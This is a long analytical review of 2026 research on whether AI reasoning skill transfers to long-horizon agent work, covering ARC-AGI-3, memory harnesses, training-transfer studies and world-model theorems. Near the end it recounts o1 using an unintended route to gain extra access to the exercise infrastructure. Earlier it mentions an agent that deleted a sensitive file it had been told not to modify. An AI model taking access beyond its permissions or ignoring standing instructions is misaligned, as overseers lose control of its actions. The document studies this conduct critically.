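Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning tends to produce this kind of mistake because it picks whichever action looks best at the moment. In their main experiments, a model answers a question by moving through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers gave the model a part of the network that contained a route to the answer. They kept the model and the scoring of options the same and changed only how the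 model chose its path.

The experiments also included traps, first steps that scored well but led to a poor part of the network. When the model chose one step at a time, it took the trap 55.6% of the time and recovered from only 5.4% of its first errors. Keeping several promising paths open didn't prevent the problem, because the model still ranked them by how good they looked so far, and it took the trap 71.9% of the time. When the model simulated several continuations and used their outcomes to re-evaluate the first step, it took the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of its first errors.

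The strategies the researchers compared performed equally well when the first step was forced to be correct, and all failed when the trap was forced instead. This is good evidence that an early choice caused most of the later failures in these networks.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses step by step can do arbitrarily badly. For any fixed rule that scores action A above action B in some situation, we can always construct an environment where A leads nowhere and B leads to a reward as large as we like. The agent takes A and gets nothing, though looking one step further would have revealed the reward.

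The proof is correct, but it doesn't separate reasoning from planning as sharply as the paper's title suggests. It fixes the scoring rule first and then constructs a world where that rule fails. If the scores already reflect long-term consequences, picking the highest score at each step is the best possible policy. A reasoner can also look ahead in its chain of thought, for example by writing "if I reboot, I'll lose the logs". Whether it is short-sighted therefore depends on what it has learned to consider.

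One of the paper's own results is consistent with this. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the look-ahead method succeeded 77.8% of the time and a basic agent 61.3%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without explicit look-ahead. The main experiments used models such as LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, released before such training became standard.

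### Which failures take over?

Tasks of different lengths usually differ in other ways too, so comparing a short repair with a long one may only show that the long one was harder. To avoid this problem, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened the same tasks. They inserted steps that no competent agent could skip, such as another permission check, or joined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 records of agents built on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 attempting web browsing, operating-system work, database queries and simulated robot handling.

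As tasks were lengthened, success stayed fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening for web tasks, and later for operating system and database tasks. If every step had the same chance of ruining the task, success would fall fastest at the start, because the chance of completing t steps would be p^t, where p is the chance of getting through each one. The delayed drop suggests another cause, such as the agent losing track of earlier information. This is uncertain, however, because length was measured in levels of added subtasks, and one level can add more steps than another.

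A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Four types, which arise while the agent works, made up 72.5% of failures: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% were false assumptions, information lost because the history had grown too long to fit, and "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores an instruction it can still see. For example, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one.

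Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks lengthen. But their main results break down failures by type of work, not task length, so the breakdown doesn't show this shift. Memory loss, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, so the first two alone account for less. The failure labels are also rough. On a sample of 40 failures, two human experts had an agreement of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

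Planning errors seem to be the more serious problem in this study, but they are hard to separate from reasoning because deciding what to do next is an inference. The forgotten instruction is a better example of a failure in an ability that mathematics exams don't test. All the conditions of an exam question appear together on the page, whereas an administrator's warning may be 200 commands back, and an agent that forgets it can drift from its assigned goal.

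### Learning a game by playing it

The sharpest contrast between strong reasoning and weak action comes from two tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles easy for people and hard for AI. One of the tests, ARC-AGI-2, measures reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average.

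The newer test replaces the puzzles with small video games (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. The model's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

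The player is given a goal but has to discover what it consists of. The player must press keys to see what they do, form a theory of the rules, guess what would finish the level, and then carry out a plan, changing it when something surprising happens. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If h is the number of actions a typical successful human took on a level and a is the number the AI took, the level is worth

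(h/a)²,

with a small allowance for beating the human. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Taking twice as many as the person earns 25%. Later levels carry more weight, so that in a game of five levels the first provides only 1/15 of the score. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games the foundation uses for outside models. A player could get that score by matching people on the first level of about four games and finishing nothing else. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By then, Google had announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a close relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

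The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score only 48% on the easier, public games. No model came close to that in March.

### Two tests, side by side

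ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that reached November 2026, gives scores on both tests for many models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
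| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

No model on the list that scored below 80% on the puzzles has scored much above 10% on the games. Among models above 80%, game scores range from 2.55% to 100%. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small differ by about two points on the puzzles but by 70 points on the games. Skill at the puzzles therefore seems necessary for the games but not sufficient, which is the one-way dependence we might expect between reasoning and repairs.

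The comparison is rough because the list doesn't give the harness behind each score, and the harness matters a great deal here. The puzzle scores may also overstate the models' reasoning ability. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, used the usual ARC code in which the number 3 stands for green, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The foundation concludes that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles but no similar games, part of the gap in early 2026 came from that difference in practice.

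Practice may also have helped to close the gap. Anthropic hasn't explained Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.16%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible factors. The foundation keeps its scored games private and makes them different from the public ones, which limits this kind of preparation but can't rule it out.

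### What the models were getting wrong

In recordings of play on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 kept trying to win but didn't apply the lessons of its failures. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model, which held the record at about 1.5%, finished three levels of one game and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth. It went through five contradictory theories of the rules and made long runs of identical clicks.

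The models could see the games well enough. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers built after studying a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so high scores with the harness partly measure the researchers' reasoning.

Results from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, support the same diagnosis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, in its better setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually carries out the solution about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. The hard part was working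 out the rules and remembering them. In the word-and-number task, by contrast, the model knew exactly what to do but made mistakes while doing it.

### Is memory the missing part?

The foundation's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which shows the model its past moves and the notes it wrote with them. But the version that OpenAI examined in July deleted the model's private chain of thought after each move, so the model had only its own brief notes as a record of why it had made that move. Once the history of moves and notes passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

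OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the model's earlier reasoning and, instead of deleting old material, used *compaction*, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't separate the effects of the two changes. But 38.3% is fairly close to OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, so the model was moderately good at learning by doing, even though the original settings had made it look very bad at it.

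GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, at a cost of about $26,000. With a harness that used OpenAI's own method of preserving reasoning and summarizing history, it scored 99.9% at a cost of about $19,000.

The results at other settings are more revealing. With the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With OpenAI's harness, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, including the one with reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the extra thinking in the standard harness probably went into working out again what the model had already worked out several moves earlier. (Scores this close to 100% leave little room for extra effort to show a benefit, and it isn't clear why "none", at 35.2%, beat "low" in the standard harness.)

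Memory still can't be the whole explanation. With the standard harness, which doesn't use OpenAI's memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of 55 points. Preserving Astra's reasoning added another 37 points. GPT-5.6 Sol with the memory features also did worse on the easier public games than Astra did without them on the harder ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also made, because it changes both the model and the harness.

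The model also has some control over its own memory. In the standard harness, Astra chose what to write in its notes, which ARC Prize found unusually precise. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording for instance the turn, its coordinates, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. Choosing what to write down requires understanding the game, so better reasoning can partly make up for a poor memory system.

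The word-and-number experiment seems to show the opposite, since the models did better when they lost their history. In that task, the only useful part of the history was the last total, and earlier mistakes led to more mistakes, whereas in the games the history contains everything the player has learned about the rules. A long repair requires the model to keep some of its history, such as the fact that the March password failed, and discard other parts, such as its mistaken theory that the disk was full. Giving the model a longer history doesn't by itself help it distinguish between the two.

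These results weaken one apparent counterexample to the idea that reasoning and goal pursuit develop together. In early 2026, some models excelled at puzzles but failed at simple games, and it was reasonable to cite them as proof that the two abilities develop separately. But a fair test of a long task must give the model a memory of its earlier thinking. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, partly agrees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers memory settings fair if they are available to every customer, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

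If memory is easy to add, a lack of it won't reliably keep strong reasoners bad at acting. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially, reached 99.95% with the company's general-purpose harness. The company is advertising its product, and the comparison means little unless both scores come from the same games. Still, OpenAI's smaller gain required no new training.

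### From minutes to days

Designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. The rules are fixed, each game has a definite end, and no other program interferes. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle a repair that takes a week. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

On METR's longer software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, although it scored 0.50% on the games. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warns that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours because too few of its present tasks are long enough. It had also found in March that its earlier modelling choices had inflated the figures for recent models by up to about a fifth.

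A 50% horizon also describes a level of reliability that few administrators would accept. If every step carried the same independent risk, the 80% horizon would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. In METR's original measurements it was shorter still, at roughly a fifth. A gap that wide suggests that models find some tasks much harder than others that take people equally long, so that they fail some short tasks and finish some very long ones. The length of a repair in human hours is then only a rough guide to whether a model can finish it.

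## Does training one ability improve the other?

Training experiments start with identical copies of one model, so they avoid the main problem with comparing different companies' models. If only one copy practises proving theorems and it then repairs more servers than the other, the practice caused the difference, unless it was luck.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Most use small open models because they are cheap to train, but a small model may improve by learning things that a large one already learned in pretraining. Many researchers are testing systems they built themselves. A model trained on theorems might also work out how to fix the server but fail to write its commands in the form the harness accepts, so the test would miss a real gain.

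### From mathematics to planning questions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning on the final answers. Two others learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model practises reproducing worked solutions word for word. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote those solutions, with a long chain of thought for one copy and without it for the other. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

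| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, long solutions | Fine-tuning, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (questions about plans) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

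Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved the model's performance in science and programming. Fine-tuning on long solutions improved its mathematics nearly as much but badly damaged its ability to follow instructions, which any agent needs. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices much less than fine-tuning did. That makes sense, since reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate text it didn't write.

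In ACPBench, the model answers questions about plans but never carries one out. This weakens the planning result, which otherwise looks like the best evidence for coupling. The size of the jump is also suspicious, because all three trained copies finished within four points of one another, including the one that had barely improved at competition mathematics. We would see the same pattern if the base model had mostly failed to give its answers in the expected form and any practice at answering questions had fixed that.

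This one test has a large effect on the paper's summary measure, the *transferability index*:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

The published scores of the reinforcement-learning copy give an index of about 84 for the four reasoning tests outside mathematics (the paper reports 79.6). Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15. Mathematics training helped with science and code, but much less than the four-test index suggests.

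The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the same collection. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually removes every strategy that it doesn't favour and leaves the others in their old proportions. For a new task, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

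P(favoured and works) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities are those of the untrained model. Suppose that, faced with a broken server, the untrained model reasons out the whole fault in advance 60% of the time, tests one thing and reads the result 20% of the time, and otherwise searches the documentation. Suppose also that only testing works. If mathematics training favours both reasoning and testing, the chance of choosing well rises from 20% to 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If it favours only reasoning in advance, the chance falls to zero. Real networks are messier, but the example shows how the same mathematics problems could help one model to act and harm another.

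### Longer problems made from short ones

Practice at short problems might still fail to prepare a model for long ones. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tests this by chaining ordinary problems together. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12 and the second problem uses the number 30. The chained version replaces the 30 with "the first answer plus 18", so the model has to solve the problems in order. It gets credit only if every answer is right.

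The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025 but only 24.6% of chains of five problems. If it had solved each problem in a chain as reliably as it solved single problems, it would have completed about 51% of the chains (0.873⁵).

The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, on either single or chained problems. By default, the reward depended only on the last answer in the chain. The table gives average scores across four mathematics benchmarks.

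| Further training | Single problems | Chained problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% |
| Chains of two | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Chains of four | 73.7% | 43.2% |

Training on single problems raised scores on single problems by eight points, but scores on chains by only about one. Training on chains improved both. On AIME 2024, the model trained on single problems solved 57.9% of single problems, so we might expect it to complete about 34% of pairs (0.579² ≈ 0.34), but it completed 16.7%. The model trained on pairs completed 34.1% of them, compared with an expected 43%.

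In this model, skill at long problems carried over to short ones much better than the reverse. Some of the advantage may come from difficulty, because a pair of problems is harder than either one alone and contains twice as much mathematics. A chain of problems is also still abstract reasoning, since conditions don't change partway through and the model never has to check what its last step did.

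### Mathematics-trained models as agents

Few experiments train a model on mathematics and then test it as an agent. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares four ways of training, some of which add games in which software can check each move. The researchers tested the models, with no further training, on household chores in ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model trained on mathematics and games with checks on its moves did best on both. On seven tests of general reasoning, most of the improvement came from mathematics, and the games added a little more. Practice at acting therefore seems to have improved the model as an agent more than mathematics alone did, without weakening its reasoning.

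*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's developers at first concentrated on difficult standalone reasoning problems. When they gave their model and a Qwen base model the same introductory training as agents, theirs did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding records of tool use to the pretraining data closed much of the gap. The two base models differed in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning practice. The developers also compared base models pretrained with and without agent data. The one with agent data learned more steadily in later reinforcement learning and reached a higher level.

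Training on reasoning can even interfere with goal pursuit. In the web-search part of *R-HORIZON*, many models trained for reasoning had lost the ability to call tools. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that models with long chains of thought tended to avoid tools on reasoning tasks and work everything out internally. A model with this habit might write at length about the probable cause of a server fault without opening the logs. The paper also found that these models were a worse starting point for agent training than ordinary instruction-following models.

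A model that reasons while it learns to act seems to adapt better to new kinds of task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on household chores and tested them in an online shop. The agent that reasoned step by step succeeded 30.5% of the time, while the one that gave its actions directly succeeded 1.0% of the time. Reasoning gave no advantage on the chores themselves, and in one comparison the agent scored 77% without it and 73% with it.

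Some of the failures above may come from the harness. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate the interface. Without further training, the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded on between 4% and 36% of a set of medical-records tasks, depending on the harness.

To separate the two kinds of knowledge, Lee and colleagues trained copies of the model on one or both of two sets of examples, then tested them on tasks that required calling software functions over several turns. The first set contained successful runs on the tasks, but through harnesses other than the one used in the test. The second contained what they call rehearsal, in which the instructions spell out every operation and the model only has to carry them out through the test harness. The copy trained only on the first set succeeded 8.5% of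 the time, the copy trained only on rehearsal succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the copy trained on both succeeded 58.8% of the time, well above the sum of the other two rates.

This matters for anyone who hopes to keep a strong reasoner from becoming an agent. A model can look incompetent at acting because it lacks a skill that involves almost no problem-solving, and someone can add that skill later. It is less clear how much abstract reasoning would then become useful, because the first set of examples taught the model these particular tasks and the experiment didn't train it on theorems.

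The training method also affects how well the ability to act transfers to new settings. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one harness sometimes reduced success on another to almost zero, while reinforcement learning on one harness did much less harm. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports a similar contrast when tool-using agents moved to a new domain. The agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy, and the fine-tuned one kept 72%. The untrained model kept 91% of its much lower accuracy, so most of the gap between the two trained agents arose because fine-tuning weakened transfer.

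### Training on action, testing on reasoning

The best-known experiment in the other direction comes from *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which built 1,978 practice environments, each with a database and tools to read or change it. An agent might check whether a flight has seats, book one and update a calendar. The tasks took more than 20 turns on average, and for many, a program checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state.

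The researchers started with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 40,000 agent records from a stronger model made by ByteDance, where many of them worked, and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. On τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-Bench, the smaller model's score rose from 26.2% to 61.8% and the larger one's from 32.4% to 65.4%. The agents kept improving as the number of practice environments grew from zero to nearly 2,000, with their average score across four kinds of agent task rising from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were fastest before 500 environments.

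Dong and colleagues also tested the smaller model on seven reasoning benchmarks, six in mathematics and one on ciphers. They report clear gains on most and no loss in core mathematics. If practice at booking flights improves competition mathematics, then training a model to act can improve its reasoning even on very different tasks.

A more ordinary explanation is that the small model may have learned to reason better by imitating the stronger model, whose records contain its reasoning as well as its actions. The small model might have learned just as much from the stronger model's solutions to algebra problems. To rule this out, researchers would have to fine-tune a second copy of the small model on the stronger model's answers to questions that involve no tools, or skip the fine-tuning and use only reinforcement learning in the environments.

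Training in synthetic environments doesn't reliably improve performance even on other agentic tasks. Dong and colleagues tested EnvScaler-8B, a rival model also trained in such environments. It did worse than Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, on software repair and on one version of Terminal-Bench.

### Can a laboratory buy agent skill separately?

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, claims roughly that training on long tasks can make a small model as good an agent as a giant one. If so, agent skill may not need a matching rise in general ability. The paper's model, Agents-A1, has 35 billion parameters, and the paper compares it with models that it says have more than a trillion.

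The team started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records, mostly of long tasks, averaging 45,000 tokens (word fragments) each. Next, the team trained specialist models for areas such as web search, science and tool use. Finally, it had a single model generate its own attempts and trained that model towards the words the relevant specialist rated as more likely at each point.

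| Test | Before training | Agents-A1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks, with web search) | 59.8 | 96.0 | 87.4 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 84.4 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2 | 43.9 | 72.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 52.2 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad (science problems) | 64.5 | 79.0 | 78.0, without tools |

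The model got much better at web search, while its performance on expert questions hardly changed. This is good evidence that developers can greatly improve one kind of agent skill without improving everything else as much. But the model already had a lot of general ability from pretraining, so the results don't show that a weak reasoner could become a good agent.

On the science tests where Agents-A1 beat larger models, it could use search, code and academic literature, while they worked without tools. The team says it withheld the tools because the larger models hadn't been trained to use them and might have been handicapped. As a result, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from training and how much from the tools. The training also included science problems solved without tools, so the science gains don't show that practice on agentic tasks improved reasoning.

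Even the change in customer-service skill depends on which baseline we use. The starting model's official score on τ²-Bench was 81.2, but the team got only 32.5 when it ran the test. Agents-A1 scored 79.8, which is 1.4 points below the official score but 47.3 points above the team's own result.

The largest models stayed far ahead on MLE-Bench-Lite, which gives an agent up to 12 hours to build and improve a machine-learning system. The team attributes the gap to the difficulty of keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and not repeating failed experiments. A long server repair needs these abilities most. They were harder to add to a small model than skill at web search, though the paper doesn't establish whether the small model lacked size, practice or reasoning ability.

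The two kinds of training also interfered with each other at first. After the initial fine-tuning, the score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 47.4 to 41.6. The team blames a conflict between two habits, thinking for a long time in one go and thinking briefly between many tool calls. Later training with specialists recovered the loss, so one model can apparently learn both habits.

### Did puzzle training make o1 persistent?

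One famous episode suggests that training on puzzles also affects how a model pursues goals. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1 describes a security exercise in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The machine had never started because of a fault in the test setup. The model explored the network and found that a second mistake gave it access to the software that ran the exercises. It used that access to start a new copy of the machine in a way that displayed the hidden text. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had gained extra access when it could not reach its goal by the intended route.

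Yudkowsky and Soares treat o1's driven behaviour as a case of transfer. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they write that nobody had trained o1 to be a hacker, only to solve "generic puzzles", and that the behaviour "comes automatically". They use this example to argue that solving hard problems requires pursuing goals.

However, o1 was assigned the goal of getting the hidden text. It did so by a route that nobody had planned, which is worrying if the administrator of a real network would have objected, but nothing in the episode suggests an aim beyond the exercise. At most, the episode shows that o1 pursued an assigned goal persistently. Whether newer models pursue goals that nobody assigned is a separate question that needs different evidence.

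We also don't know what the same model would have done in the broken exercise before its training on puzzles. Pretraining alone could have taught o1 every step, since the internet has many guides to restarting failed machines and accounts of how people solved security exercises. OpenAI has not published a full list of what it trained o1 on afterwards, and "generic puzzles" is Yudkowsky and Soares's description. If that later training included programming or work with computer systems, the exercise was more similar to o1's training than they suggest.

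Their explanation could still be partly right. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it, so a model that tries another approach after a dead end will earn more reward than one that stops. Cheng and colleagues' account of strategies suggests how a preference for trying another approach could spread from algebra to fixing a broken machine. But "automatically" is too strong, because many other models that learned to solve puzzles by long reasoning became less likely to use tools or lost the ability to call them, and a model can't explore a network without using tools.

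To test this directly, researchers could train one of two copies of a base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then teach both copies to use the same harness. They would give each copy several hundred tasks in which the intended method does not work, and count how often it gives up, reports the fault or finds a workaround. Some workarounds should require access that the instructions forbid. If the mathematics-trained copy tried more of the permitted workarounds but still avoided the forbidden ones, the training would have made it more persistent without making it more willing to disobey instructions.

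## What computations could reasoning and goal pursuit share?

The most obvious way that practice at mathematics could make a model better at repairs is through computation that both tasks use. There are four main candidates, each useful both for writing a proof and for repairing the web server.

| Computation | In a proof | In the server repair |
|---|---|---|
| World model: predicting what an action leads to | Knowing what an equation becomes after squaring both sides | Knowing that a reboot clears temporary memory |
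| Look-ahead search: comparing sequences of actions before taking one | Seeing that a lemma would finish the proof if one more inequality held | Seeing that the old backup is useless unless the record of later transactions survives |
| Goal memory: keeping the required outcome in view | Remembering that the theorem covers all primes, including 2 | Remembering after 200 commands that the shop has to take payments |
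| Progress check: comparing the current state with the goal | Checking that each line follows from earlier ones | Making a test purchase |

The two tasks differ most in how a model checks its progress. It can check a proof by reasoning further, but to check a repair it has to get new information from the server, and that information may contradict what it expected.

### What a competent agent has to know

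*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a predictive model of its environment.

In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses among at least two actions in each. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state eventually, then be in that state at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

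The agent receives a goal together with the history so far, and returns an action without any randomness. It doesn't have to be perfect. But for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

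The proof works by having the agent bet on outcomes. Suppose restarting a hung database works 70% of the time, but we don't know this. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green key and then have at most r of the next ten restarts succeed, or press a red key and then have more than r succeed. The agent can't affect how often restarts work, so it does best by pressing the key for the more likely outcome. At r = 6 it should press red, because the chance of six or fewer successes is only 35%. At r = 7 it should press green, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. From this switch, we can infer that restarts work about 70% of the time without asking the agent for a probability. We can reconstruct the whole world model by repeating this for every state and action.

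Deeper goals give more precise estimates. If the true chance is 70% and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101, the estimate is off by at most seven percentage points. The same limit holds for an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best, if it can do so on goals of depth 901. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore know its environment well if it can maintain that level of performance on deep enough goals.

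Goals that concern only the next state are an exception. To pursue them perfectly, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent needs a world model when its goals require it to chain steps together.

Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. Richens and colleagues tested their method on such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random, as language-model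 agents usually do. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a success rate more than half that of the best possible agent, and the estimates are less precise. Both versions still assume that there is a way back from every state, which isn't true in some real settings, such as a server whose only backup has been erased.

### Why the theorem runs only one way

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. A huge table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues therefore say they have shown that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

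We also can't reverse the theorem and infer goals from a world model. Richens and colleagues describe how any two of a goal, a world model and a policy can determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. A world model alone determines neither of the others, so a system could predict servers perfectly and have no tendency to repair or wreck them. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to be such a system.

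Richens and colleagues point out that a good world model is, in principle, enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. A developer who had such a model would only need to add a goal and a search over possible actions. The search might take a lot of computation, but the system wouldn't need to learn anything more about the world.

The theorem also doesn't establish that reasoning and goal pursuit are coupled, because it links competence in one environment to a model of that same environment. An agent that is excellent at repairing servers must know how servers behave, but it may know nothing about prime numbers. Even if proofs and repairs each require a world model, a network could use two separate models in different parts of itself. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out whether the two tasks share any.

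### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

A network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them, such as a move the network will make later. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations partway through a run and check whether the output changes. In *activation patching*, they replace some activations with those from a run on a slightly different input.

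Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used these methods on Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines its network with an ordinary search program that plays out possible continuations. The team removed the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks bad unless one has foreseen the rook move.

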